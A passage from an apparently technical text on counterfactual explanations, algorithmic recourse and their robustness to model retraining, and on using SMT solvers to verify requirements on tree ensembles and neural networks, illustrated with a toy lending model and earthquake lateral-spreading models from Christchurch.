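Both counterfactuals are true statements about the model, but they aren't equally good advice. Adding collateral produces (1,1,1), the only input for which the model's output violates the lender's rule against approving anyone with an open default. An applicant who follows this advice pledges a car or a house for a loan that the lender never meant to offer. Clearing the default is compatible with the rule, but whether it is good advice depends on facts outside the model, such as whether the applicant can afford to repay the debt.

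The collateral route is more useful to an auditor because it is a counterexample to the rule. Finding it this way takes some luck. The closest approved inputs to (0,0,0) are (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and neither has a default, so explaining that refusal wouldn't reveal the violation. A better way to look for violations is to fix C at 1 and search for any input the model approves, however far it is from a real applicant.

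Counterfactuals can also show that a model depends on a protected attribute. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and LSAT scores. When they asked what would give two Black students an average predicted grade, the closest counterfactuals changed the students' race to white, so the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change their race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this doesn't show race was irrelevant to those students' predicted grades, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

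Only an exhaustive search, which lists every input or uses a solver, can show that no counterfactual exists. For example, changing one feature at a time from (0,0,1) never produces an approval, but changing two does. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, treat a verifier's timeout as inconclusive, and a heuristic search that finds nothing is inconclusive too.

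### How the distance picks the answer

The distance measure often determines which of many valid counterfactuals people see. Wachter and colleagues repeated the law-school search with three measures, allowing race to take only its two recorded values. The table shows the changes that would give each student an average predicted grade.

| Distance | Black student, GPA 3.3, LSAT 28.0 | White student, GPA 3.7, LSAT 48.0 |
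|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white | GPA −1.6, LSAT 45.9, white |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4, white | GPA 3.5, LSAT 33.1, white |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | GPA 3.3, LSAT 33.5, white | GPA 3.7, LSAT 32.4, white |

The first measure treats one grade point and one exam point as equal changes. Grades vary much less than exam scores, so it recommends enormous changes in grades, including a negative average. Wachter and colleagues prefer the third measure:

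$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. Absolute differences tend to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the result easier to explain.

This measure has a problem with yes/no features. If fewer than half of the applicants have a default, the median is 0 and most values equal it, so the MAD is also 0 and the formula divides by zero. Kostrzewa and Zięba use the standard deviation instead. Suppose a tenth of the lender's applicants have a default and half have collateral. Clearing the default is then a distance of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3, and adding collateral is a distance of 1/0.5 = 2. The closest counterfactual is now the one that adds collateral, which breaks the lender's rule, and it is closest only because defaults are rare.

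Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. That helps if the lender chooses them in good faith. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out that a bank and a refused applicant have opposing interests. Because so many valid explanations are available, the bank can pick those that suit it, and the applicant can't detect this. They conclude that such explanations can't serve their legal purpose in a dispute. The collateral example supports at least part of their argument, because a lender that prefers secured loans could recommend collateral to everyone without saying anything false about its model.

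Limiting each feature to its normal range rules out a grade average of −1.6, but not an unrealistic combination of normal values. Returning the nearest real case from the training data that the model approves can avoid such combinations, but it usually requires a bigger change. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, Kostrzewa and Zięba found an average distance of 0.86 for this method and 0.44 for Wachter and colleagues' search.

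### Changing an input and changing a person's circumstances

*Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) describes *recourse* as an account of how people can change their features to get a positive outcome. Many papers use "algorithmic recourse" and "counterfactual explanation" interchangeably, but a counterfactual changes some inputs while holding the others fixed, which people's actions rarely do.

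The applicant (0,1,1) has collateral and a default but no income. Clearing the default would give (0,1,0), which the model approves. But if the applicant can repay the debt only by selling the collateral, the result is (0,0,0), and the model declines again. The applicant (0,0,1), by contrast, needs two changes but might get both by finding a steady job, if the wages then pay off the debt.

Predicting such effects requires a causal model of how the features influence one another. Wachter and colleagues deliberately do without one, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to lay people, and that people can also use counterfactuals to check their records for errors. An error in one field needn't affect the others, so treating features as independent is reasonable for that purpose. It is less reasonable when people use counterfactuals as advice. In the paper's diabetes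 example, a woman would have a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3, but she can't change her insulin level without affecting anything else.

Applicants may also slightly miss the recommended value. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work on computing regions of counterfactuals that stay valid under small perturbations. Ross and colleagues instead train the model so that recourse exists with high probability. Both approaches concern changes that would alter a decision, while Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, prove "even if" statements about changes that would leave it the same.

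### When the model changes

Suppose the lender discovers that its model breaks the rule and changes the default's weight from −1 to −4. The applicant who added collateral now scores 2 + 2 − 4 − 1 = −1 and is refused, while the one who cleared the default still scores 1 and gets the loan. The collateral route had the higher score under the old model, so a larger margin over the threshold did not protect the applicant from this change.

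Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often this happens with real data. They trained a model on one dataset and generated counterfactuals for the people it refused. They then trained the same kind of model on a second dataset and counted how many of those counterfactuals the second model refused. The pairs of datasets were bail records from 1978 and 1980, school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and a German credit dataset before and after corrections. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method that the second model refused.

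| Model | Bail | Schools | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3 | 66.0 | 3.9 |
| Random forest | 0.7 | 76.5 | 36.8 |
| Boosted trees | 0.5 | 57.1 | 23.7 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Small neural network | 91.4 | 50 | no counterfactuals found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1 | 30.3 | 0 |

A model's accuracy doesn't predict whether its counterfactuals will remain valid after retraining. Both neural networks were about 99% accurate on the bail data before and after retraining, yet retraining invalidated nearly all the counterfactuals for one and almost none for the other. The school figures deserve less weight because each dataset had fewer than 130 students. Counterfactuals based on a causal model, which was available only for the credit data, failed in 0% of cases for logistic regression, 12.5% for boosted trees and 96% for random forests.

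Rawal and colleagues also explain why cheap counterfactuals are fragile. Suppose a linear model's decision boundary moves by δ against the applicants without tilting. If the counterfactuals lie beyond the old boundary at exponentially distributed distances with an average of 1/ρ, the share that fails is

$$1-e^{-\rho\delta}$$

A move of a tenth of the average distance invalidates about 10% of counterfactuals, and a move of the full average distance invalidates 63%. A search that minimises distance from the original input stops just past the boundary, so even a small move can be large compared with the counterfactual's distance from the boundary.

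Many counterfactuals fail after even routine retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five small networks on each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of every network, using eight kinds of change, including a new random starting point, resampled data and a different architecture. On average, only 52% to 68% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still produced the intended prediction, depending on the dataset. Resampling the training data changed more test predictions than any other kind of change, but still only 4.9%. The counterfactuals fail more often because they are close to the decision boundary by design, while most test cases are farther from it.

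### Proofs over a set of nearby models

A robust method has to specify which future models it covers. In *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) replace each model parameter w with the interval from w − δ to w + δ, then compute a lower limit on the output for the counterfactual. If this limit is still on the approved side of the decision threshold, every one of the infinitely many models with parameters in these intervals classifies the counterfactual as approved.

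For the toy model, the proof takes one line per counterfactual. If the default is cleared, the score depends only on the income weight and the constant, so the lowest possible score is (2 − δ) + (−1 − δ) = 1 − 2δ. If collateral is added instead, the score depends on all four parameters, and the lowest possible score is 2 − 4δ. The second score starts twice as high but falls twice as fast as δ grows, so both stay above 0 as long as δ is less than 0.5. The lender's repair changed one weight by 3, so no such proof covers it, although one of the two counterfactuals remained valid.

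The calculation is much harder for neural networks. Jiang and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, a form of exact optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their RNCE method searches for the nearest training case that passes the test. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) combines the same kind of lower limit with a requirement that the counterfactual lie in a plausible region. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether a counterfactual fails for some model in the set is NP-complete, which practically rules out an exact method that scales to all large networks.

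The set can also include models that shouldn't matter. In an example from *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024), interval bounds fail to certify a counterfactual because one linear model in the set gives it the wrong class. But that model also changes the decision on the original input, so the person would no longer need the counterfactual. Once the set excludes all such models, the proof succeeds.

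### Probabilistic guarantees

Marzari and colleagues' method, APΔS, tests a counterfactual on models sampled at random from the set. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's configuration, the counterfactual passes if all 1,378 sampled models give it the desired outcome. If fewer than 99.5% of the models in the set did so, it would have at most about a 0.1% chance of passing, since 0.995 to the power 1,378 is roughly 0.001. This guarantee is statistical, and up to one model in 200 may still give a different outcome.

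BetaRCE, a 2025 method, samples retrained models instead of nearby parameters. The benchmark used 32 networks trained on resampled data and required 95% confidence that at least 90% of such networks would approve. With a uniform prior, all 32 must approve, because 31 isn't enough. The guarantee covers only the kinds of retraining that the user chooses to sample.

Two methods from 2026 also use a distribution over models. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, require high predicted confidence and low variance in the prediction, and derive probabilistic guarantees from these two conditions. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set the minimum average probability that an ensemble of retrained models must give the desired class. However, the average can meet this minimum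 even when some of the models predict a different class. For example, if two-thirds of the models give the desired class a probability of 0.8 and the other third give it 0.2, the average is 0.6.

Kostrzewa and Zięba tested several robust methods against the same changed networks. "Survival" below is the percentage of requests that produced a counterfactual valid for the current network and, on average, for the changed ones. Distance is the average change per feature, scaled by MAD.

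| Method | How it chooses | HELOC: survival | HELOC: distance | Breast cancer: survival | Breast cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | close to the input | 52.0 | 0.44 | 67.8 | 1.16 |
| Nearest neighbour | nearest favourable training case | 83.1 | 0.86 | 94.8 | 1.55 |
| APΔS | sampled parameter changes | 93.8 | 0.36 | 53.1 | 0.69 |
| BetaRCE | 32 retrained networks | 97.7 | 0.92 | 97.0 | 1.86 |
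| RNCE | proof over parameter intervals | 99.2 | 0.95 | 98.5 | 1.57 |
| RobX, balanced | stable output nearby | 100.0 | 0.96 | 99.9 | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict | very stable output nearby | 100.0 | 1.37 | 100.0 | 2.62 |

Among methods without a proof about future models, RobX's counterfactuals survived most often. RobX moves a counterfactual towards training cases where the current model's output is stable. On HELOC, its strict version required about three times as much change from applicants as Wachter and colleagues' method. More durable counterfactuals don't always require more change, though. APΔS found counterfactuals that were closer than those from Wachter and colleagues' method on all four datasets and more durable on three. The older method's search evidently missed closer valid points, which may partly explain its poor results.

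The breast cancer results show how narrow a guarantee can be. APΔS's counterfactuals survived 94% of small random parameter changes, but only 11% of retrainings from a new random starting point. Its certificates covered parameter changes of up to about 0.0075, a limit estimated from brief updates to the existing network. When Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated this limit from independently trained networks instead, it was between 0.62 and 0.71, and the method found no counterfactual for any of the 15 requests they tried. RNCE's proofs covered changes of only up to 0.005. Its counterfactuals survived retraining anyway, but Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks, not to the proofs.

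Computing time was less of an obstacle on these small networks. APΔS typically took 2.6 seconds per request and hit its 30-second limit in 43 of 3,093 cases. BetaRCE took about 0.02 seconds, not counting the time to train its 32 extra networks. The benchmark didn't test whether the recommended changes were plausible or whether a person could make them.

A guarantee for one definition of model change doesn't carry over to another. Marzari and colleagues show this for bounded parameter changes and "naturally occurring" ones, which may alter the parameters freely as long as the prediction stays the same on average and varies little. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, criticise both definitions. A parameter bound is too strict because it usually includes inaccurate models that nobody would deploy. The second definition can be too lenient because it leaves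 out accurate models whose predictions vary widely. They prefer to consider all models with nearly the same loss as the current one (the *Rashomon set*).

### Who bears the cost

Ganesh and colleagues argue that robust methods put the burden of the lender's freedom to change its model on the applicant. They ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets, using one half of each dataset for the original model and the other half for its replacements. In most settings, the more often the advice remained valid for the replacement models, the larger the gap between demographic groups in "social burden", which is a group's refusal rate multiplied by the average change its refused members must make.

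Their explanation is that durable counterfactuals lie where favourable training cases clearly outnumber unfavourable ones, and that these regions mostly reflect the majority's behaviour. They prove the first claim for models flexible enough to fit any labelling of the training data. That excludes logistic regression, one of the three model types they tested, for which the evidence is only a correlation.

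They propose that the lender train k acceptable replacement models and deploy one that keeps its earlier advice valid. If a random replacement would approve a given applicant with probability p, the chance that at least one of k does is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.5 and k = 10, this is 99.9%. But the formula is for one applicant, and a lender deploys one model for everybody. If the promises to ten applicants each have an independent 0.5 chance of holding, all ten hold under a random model about once in a thousand times, and choosing among ten models raises that only to about 1%. In their experiments, Ganesh and colleagues therefore picked the model under which the most promises held. Choosing from 10 models helped and from 100 helped more, though some promises still failed.

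Model selection can't keep the advice to add collateral valid. The new model would have to approve (1,1,1), and any model that does so violates the lender's rule.

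## Writing a requirement and checking it with a solver

The counterfactual search in the lending example found a violation of the lender's rule by luck. A solver can search for violations directly, or prove that there are none. Somebody first has to write both the rule and the model as formulas.

### From a rule to a query

For the toy lending model, the procedure has seven steps.

1. *State the requirement.* If C = 1, the score must be 0 or less.
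2. *Fix the input domain.* A, B and C can each be 0 or 1.
3. *Encode the model.* The score is 2A + 2B − C − 1, which is already a formula.
4. *Assert the negation.* If the rule doesn't hold for every input, some input breaks it, and an input breaks an if–then rule only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The query is therefore "C = 1 and 2A + 2B − C − 1 > 0".
5. *Run the solver.* With C = 1, the inequality reduces to A + B > 1, so A and B must both be 1. The solver returns (1,1,1).
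6. *Validate the counterexample.* The lender runs the real model on (1,1,1). It scores 2 and approves, so the violation isn't just a mistake in the encoding.
7. *Repair and check again.* Suppose the lender changes the default's weight from −1 to −3. The inequality becomes A + B > 2, which no applicant can satisfy, so the rule is proved.

An SMT solver, which handles formulas combining logic and arithmetic, reports "sat" in step 5 and "unsat" in step 7. The query describes a violation, so "sat" is the bad result.

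After the repair, the highest score of any applicant with a default is exactly 0, which is just low enough. The decision changes for only one of the eight applicants, (1,1,1).

### Decision trees as formulas

Many models for tabular data are sums of decision trees. Each tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The model adds up the numbers from all its trees. A tree translates directly into nested if-then-else expressions. Kumar, whose study of earthquake damage was discussed earlier, gives an example with two small trees. In this example, g is the groundwater depth in metres, p is the strength of the shaking, and ℓ is the distance to the nearest free face in kilometres. The first tree's output, h₁, depends on g and p.

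| | p below 0.42 | p 0.42 or more |
|---|---|---|
| g below 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| g 2.5 or more | −0.1 | 0.05 |

The second tree's output is h₂ = If(ℓ < 1, 0.2, −0.3), which means 0.2 if ℓ is below 1 and −0.3 otherwise. The first tree needs three If expressions. The outer one tests g, and the two inner ones test p.

The model predicts that the ground will spread sideways if h₁ + h₂ is above 0. Suppose the rule is that the model must never predict this where groundwater is deeper than 5 m. The query is "g > 5 and h₁ + h₂ > 0". Since g is above 2.5, h₁ can only be −0.1 or 0.05. If h₁ is 0.05 and the second tree adds 0.2, the sum is 0.25, so the solver can return g = 5.5, p = 0.45 and ℓ = 0.5 as a counterexample.

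Because each leaf holds a constant, a sum of trees divides the input domain into finitely many boxes and has the same output everywhere in a box. A solver for this kind of arithmetic therefore always finishes in principle, even though the inputs are continuous, but it may take a long time. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) counts 2^(dB) combinations of paths through B trees of depth d, which is 2⁵⁰⁰ for 100 trees of depth 5. Most of these combinations are impossible, for example because they require g < 2 in one tree and g > 3 in another. Kumar's main model has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves, so it has at most 2,280 thresholds, which over four features produce at most about 10¹¹ boxes. A solver can rule out large numbers of boxes at once.

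The number of possible boxes grows very quickly as features are added. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-complete and presents a tool that returns bounds on the output when an exact answer cannot feasibly be computed. Another approach is to train models that are easy to check. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues) builds on a restricted class of tree ensembles whose robustness a verifier can check in polynomial time.

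### Four requirements for predicting ground movement

The 2011 earthquake caused spreading at 42% of Kumar's 7,291 Christchurch sites, meaning that the ground there moved sideways by more than 0.3 m. The models predict spreading from four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, slope, and peak ground acceleration, which measures shaking as a multiple of gravity (g). Kumar wrote four requirements for the models.

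| Requirement | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Deep groundwater | Predict no spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m |
| Shaking | Never lower the score when shaking increases and the other features stay the same |
| Distance | Predict no spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face if shaking is below 0.35 g |
| Flat ground | Obey the distance rule where the slope is below 0.1% |

The 5 m limit is deliberately cautious, since earlier research found that liquefaction has negligible effects at the surface once groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m. The input domain covers groundwater depths from 0.37 to 6.05 m, distances up to 3.29 km, slopes up to 10.5% and shaking from 0.33 to 0.57 g. All but two of the sites lie inside this domain.

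Kumar checked XGBoost models and Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs). XGBoost trains decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. An EBM adds up one curve per feature and a table for each of several pairs of features, and people can plot and inspect these curves and tables. "Constrained" in the table below means that training forced the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases.

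| Model | Deep groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | violated | violated | violated | violated | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, three features constrained | violated | proved | violated | violated | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | violated | violated | violated | violated | 80.1% |
| EBM, shaking constrained | violated | proved | violated | violated | 70.5% |
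| EBM, all four features constrained | violated | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

The solver took less than a second to refute each requirement for the unconstrained XGBoost model. EBMs produce longer formulas, and one query on the distance rule took 22 minutes.

The most constrained model satisfies three of the four requirements, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because any model that obeys the distance rule must also obey the flat-ground rule, which covers only some of the same sites. Kumar included the flat-ground rule to see whether violations persist where spreading is least likely.

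### What monotonicity constraints can fix

A model is *monotone* in feature j if raising that feature alone never lowers the score:

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\;\; \big(x_j \le x'_j \;\wedge\; x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \ne j\big) \Rightarrow f(x) \le f(x')$$

The shaking requirement has this form. It compares two inputs, so the query contains two copies of the model. For the constrained XGBoost model, the query took 480 seconds. Kumar also proved the same result in 0.6 seconds by checking the 100 trees separately. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, the sum of the outputs can't fall either.

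This shortcut can't show that a model breaks the requirement, because one tree's output may fall at a threshold where another's rises by more. Kumar reports 272 falling segments in the unconstrained EBM's shaking curve as a violation, but the tables for pairs of features could have offset them. A separate test gives better evidence. Kumar increased the shaking step by step at sampled site profiles, and the unconstrained EBMs broke the requirement on 116 of 120.

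Monotonicity fixes the direction of an effect but not the level of the output, so it can't guarantee the other three requirements. In the original toy model, for example, income and collateral never lower the score and a default never raises it, yet the model still approves (1,1,1).

Monotonicity does make those requirements easier to check. Among applicants with a default, (1,1,1) has the highest score in a monotone model, so running that one case shows whether the model meets the lender's rule. Similarly, if the fully constrained EBM is monotone in all four features, the riskiest site with deep groundwater has groundwater just over 5 m deep, zero distance to the free face, the steepest slope and the strongest shaking. Running the model on that site would check the deep-groundwater rule without a solver.

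For this model, the solver returned a site with groundwater at 5.003 m, a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g, which the model gives a 50.3% probability of spreading. A solver returns any violation it finds, not necessarily the worst, so this result does not establish Kumar's claim that the model breaks the rule "by a thin margin". A steeper slope or stronger shaking could raise the probability further. For the unconstrained XGBoost model, for example, the solver's counterexample for deep groundwater had a probability of 52%, but Kumar describes another with 91%. Measuring the worst violation requires maximising the score over all inputs with deep groundwater, and Devos and colleagues treat verification as an optimisation problem of this kind.

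### Repairs and their cost

The constraints reduced accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points. Kumar trained 33 models, and none was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant. For most of them, Kumar tested only the shaking requirement, and only on the 120 sampled profiles. Those tests are enough to show that the more accurate models fail, but not to prove that the others comply.

The results also don't show that meeting the requirements has to reduce accuracy this much. Kumar mentions overriding the output as a possible repair but didn't test it. Wherever one of the rules forbids a prediction of spreading, the program would replace a positive score with 0. Adding this override to the constrained XGBoost model would satisfy all four requirements, because it can't make the score fall as shaking increases. The loss of accuracy would depend on how many sites the rules cover and how many of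 those spread. The model could still predict spreading with high confidence at a depth of 4.99 m and none at 5.01 m, so an override can satisfy a rule without making predictions near the rule's limit more sensible.

A solver's counterexamples can also guide training. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a model that detects websites which secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. Such sites run many background processes, called web workers, so a site's suspicion score should never fall as the number of workers grows. The verifier finds two sites that are identical except that one has one web worker and the other has three, and the site with three gets the lower score. The algorithm adds a constraint that rules out this pair of scores, retrains the model and checks it again, keeping all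 earlier constraints.

On a dataset of Twitter spam accounts, Chen and colleagues enforced five properties at once. Compared with an ordinary XGBoost model, the true positive rate fell by 5.4% and the false positive rate rose by 0.1%. The algorithm always stops, and any model it returns satisfies the properties, but it may stop without finding a model.

Kumar says the available constraints can't express conditions on several features together, which is true of the options built into XGBoost and EBMs. But the method of Chen and colleagues accepts any rule of the form "if the inputs meet these conditions, the outputs lie in this convex set" (one that contains every point between any two of its members), and all four of Kumar's requirements fit that form. Nobody has reported the method's accuracy on the Christchurch data.

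### The feature that ranked last

Kumar uses one violation to compare verification with SHAP. At a site with groundwater 5.65 m deep, the unconstrained XGBoost model predicts spreading with 91% probability, which breaks the deep-groundwater rule. The SHAP values, in log-odds, are as follows.

| Feature | Value at the site | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to free face | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
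| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

Groundwater depth, the only feature in the rule, ranks last. Kumar argues that an engineer would take this ranking to mean a nearby free face, strong shaking and a steep slope, and would find the prediction reasonable.

The SHAP value of −0.12 correctly shows that, compared with typical sites, this site's deep groundwater made very little difference to the model's output. This also describes the fault, since depth should have overridden everything else. An engineer who knew the rule would see from the depth of 5.65 m and the prediction of spreading that the model had broken it, without SHAP or a solver. The SHAP values could then help with the repair by showing which features outweighed the depth. An engineer who didn't know the rule couldn't have spotted the violation or asked a solver to check for it.

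Kumar also overstates the solver's result, writing that verification proves any input with groundwater deeper than 5 m violates the rule. The query tests only whether *some* such input does. To prove that they all do, the solver would have to return "unsat" for a different query, "g > 5 and score ≤ 0". In the two-tree example, deep-groundwater sites within 1 km of a free face break the rule, while those farther away obey it.

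SHAP also first revealed the models' odd response to shaking. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024), in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, plotted SHAP values for an earlier XGBoost model. Strong shaking of 0.532 g at one site had a SHAP value of −2.05, while weaker shaking of 0.376 g at another had a value of +1.29. These values led them to check the training data, where 83% of the sites with shaking above 0.52 g hadn't spread. The strongly shaken sites that hadn't spread were mostly on higher ground and farther from the river.

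Those SHAP plots gave a reason to check whether increasing the shaking at one site could lower the model's score, but they couldn't prove it because they compared different sites. Kumar's solver found a case where it does. Raising the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 g, with everything else fixed, lowers the score by 0.15.

Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, similarly combined the two kinds of evidence for a model that diagnoses breast cancer. They used a solver to find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction, widening the search by 1% at a time until a counterfactual appeared. Two features that LIME and SHAP rated as highly important often needed only a tiny change to reverse the prediction, which the attributions alone wouldn't have shown. The researchers therefore advise doctors to measure those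 features very accurately.

### A grid of 1.6 billion points

Kumar also compared the solver with testing on a grid of 200 evenly spaced values for each of the four features, or 1.6 billion points. Running the unconstrained XGBoost model on every point took 184 seconds and found no violation of the distance rule, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds.

The violations lie between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face, on almost flat ground. The grid's nearest distances are about 2.496 and 2.513 km, so it has no points in that strip. Only 2% of its points meet the rule's conditions, so the other 98% do not test it. A tester who tried distances just above the 2.5 km limit might well have found a violation, and random points might have done better than evenly spaced ones.

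An even grid is therefore a weak alternative. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* describes a better kind of enumeration, which uses the trees' thresholds to group inputs that must get the same output, so checking every group amounts to a proof.

### Requirements and limits that people choose

Three of Kumar's requirements forbid predictions of spreading in certain places, and the shaking requirement constrains only the direction in which predictions change with shaking. None of the four requires the model to ever predict spreading. A model that always predicts "no spreading" satisfies them all and is right for 58% of the sites, about nine percentage points below the most constrained EBM. For someone deciding where to build, missing a real hazard could be much worse than a false alarm, but none of the requirements limits missed hazards.

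The requirements also don't cover shallow groundwater. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, found an EBM that lowered its prediction of spreading where groundwater was shallower than 0.7 m, the opposite of what engineers expect. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and only two of them had spread. A model could learn this pattern and still pass all four of Kumar's checks.

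Results can depend on the exact limits in a requirement. If the violations of the distance rule all lie in the strip up to 2.505 km, the same XGBoost model would have satisfied a rule that started at 2.51 km. The deep-groundwater violation is less sensitive to the limit. Kumar repeated that query with limits from 3 to 6 m in half-metre steps, and the model failed every time. Kumar describes the limits as specific to Christchurch, so engineers elsewhere would have to choose their own and run the checks again.

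A result of "violated" can mean that the requirement fails in a strip 5 m wide or across most of the domain, so it helps to measure how much of the domain is affected. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, do this for the fairness requirement that changing a protected feature such as race shouldn't change the output by more than a set amount. They count the boxes in which some input breaks the requirement, with a statistical guarantee on the error of the count. The count isn't a failure rate, because boxes differ in size and in how many real people they contain.

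A proof also applies only inside the chosen domain. Suppose the lender starts recording the number of incomes in a household, so that A can be 2. An applicant with two incomes, collateral and a default scores 4 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 2 in the repaired model, which approves the loan. The proof was correct, but it covered only A = 0 and A = 1.

A tree model's score, by contrast, stops changing once a feature passes its last threshold. Kumar's models would therefore give a site with shaking of 0.9 g the same score as an otherwise identical site at 0.57 g when both are past that threshold. A proved rule may well still hold beyond the range of the data, but no site in the data supports the prediction at 0.9 g.

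A domain can also be too wide. Limits on each feature allow combinations that may not occur in nature. For example, the counterexample for the fully constrained EBM is a site only 3 m from a free face with groundwater more than 5 m deep. Kumar suggests restricting counterexamples to inputs that resemble the data. That would avoid giving up accuracy to fix impossible cases, but the proof would no longer cover unusual sites.

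### The formula and the program that runs

The solver checks a formula, but the real model may calculate slightly differently. Suppose the lender divides all the weights of the repaired toy model by ten. In exact arithmetic, (1,1,1) still scores 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0. A computer using standard double-precision arithmetic can't store these decimals exactly and gets about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is above 0, so the program approves the loan. A solver would find this violation if it used the stored values, but it would prove the rule if it used the decimals as written.

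Kumar took several precautions against such errors. XGBoost uses 32-bit numbers, so Kumar converted the thresholds and features to that format before encoding them. The constant that XGBoost adds to every score is stored separately from the trees, and leaving it out would shift every result. Kumar also ran each counterexample through the real model.

When the solver returns a counterexample, running the real model on that input can show whether it is false. An "unsat" result comes with no input to test, so this check can't catch a false proof. A proof can be false because the solver adds the trees' outputs exactly, while the program may round after each addition. One precaution is to prove a slightly stricter rule, for example that the score stays below −0.001. In the toy model, changing the default's weight from −3 to −4 would leave a margin of one point.

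### Whether the rule fits the ground

Kumar says that the proof applies to the model and not to the physical system. This matters for the shaking requirement, which Kumar calls a first-principles consequence of soil dynamics. Stronger shaking should make spreading more likely if everything else about a site stays the same, but the requirement holds only the model's other three features fixed. Those features don't include soil type or elevation, and in the 2024 study many of the most strongly shaken sites lay on high ground. Among sites that match on those three features, the share that spread could therefore fall as shaking increases, and a model that predicted this share perfectly would break the requirement.

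The 2026 study by Hsiao and colleagues may include such a case. They edited their EBM's curves to agree with engineering knowledge, which reduced its test accuracy from 80% to 75% and raised false alarms from 6.9% to 12.2% of the test sites. One site, 90 m from the river with shaking of 0.52 g, hadn't spread. The original model predicted this correctly, although it treated a nearby river combined with strong shaking as strong evidence against spreading. The edited model treated the combination as evidence for spreading and got the site wrong. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a factor missing from the data, such as soil type, prevented the spreading.

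They consider the edited model more trustworthy because its reasoning agrees with physics. That makes sense if engineers want to use it in another city, where strong shaking may not coincide with resistant soil. But the original model was more accurate for Christchurch itself.

The recorded data can also be wrong. In the 2024 study, the model missed spreading at a site recorded as 2.1 km from the river, because the distance calculation had left out a small stream nearby. A proof of the distance rule covers only the recorded distance, even when water is much closer.

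## Proving requirements on neural networks

A neural network can be written as a formula, like a linear score or a sum of decision trees, but it divides into far more cases. Most proofs concern networks built from *ReLU units* (rectified linear units). Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant and outputs max(0, z). A unit is either active (z is above 0) or inactive, so each added unit can double the number of cases, and 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

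The cases are also harder to check than a tree ensemble's boxes. The boundary between a unit's two cases is a slanted plane that can depend on every input, and in deeper layers it bends wherever an earlier unit changes case. Within one combination of cases, the output is a linear function rather than a constant, so finding its highest value means solving a system of linear inequalities. Verifying tree ensembles is also NP-complete, so networks are harder to verify in practice but are not in a harder complexity class.

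### Why exact verification is NP-complete

For a problem in NP, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. Here the solution is a counterexample, and checking it takes one run of the network. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, including deciding whether a logical formula can be true.

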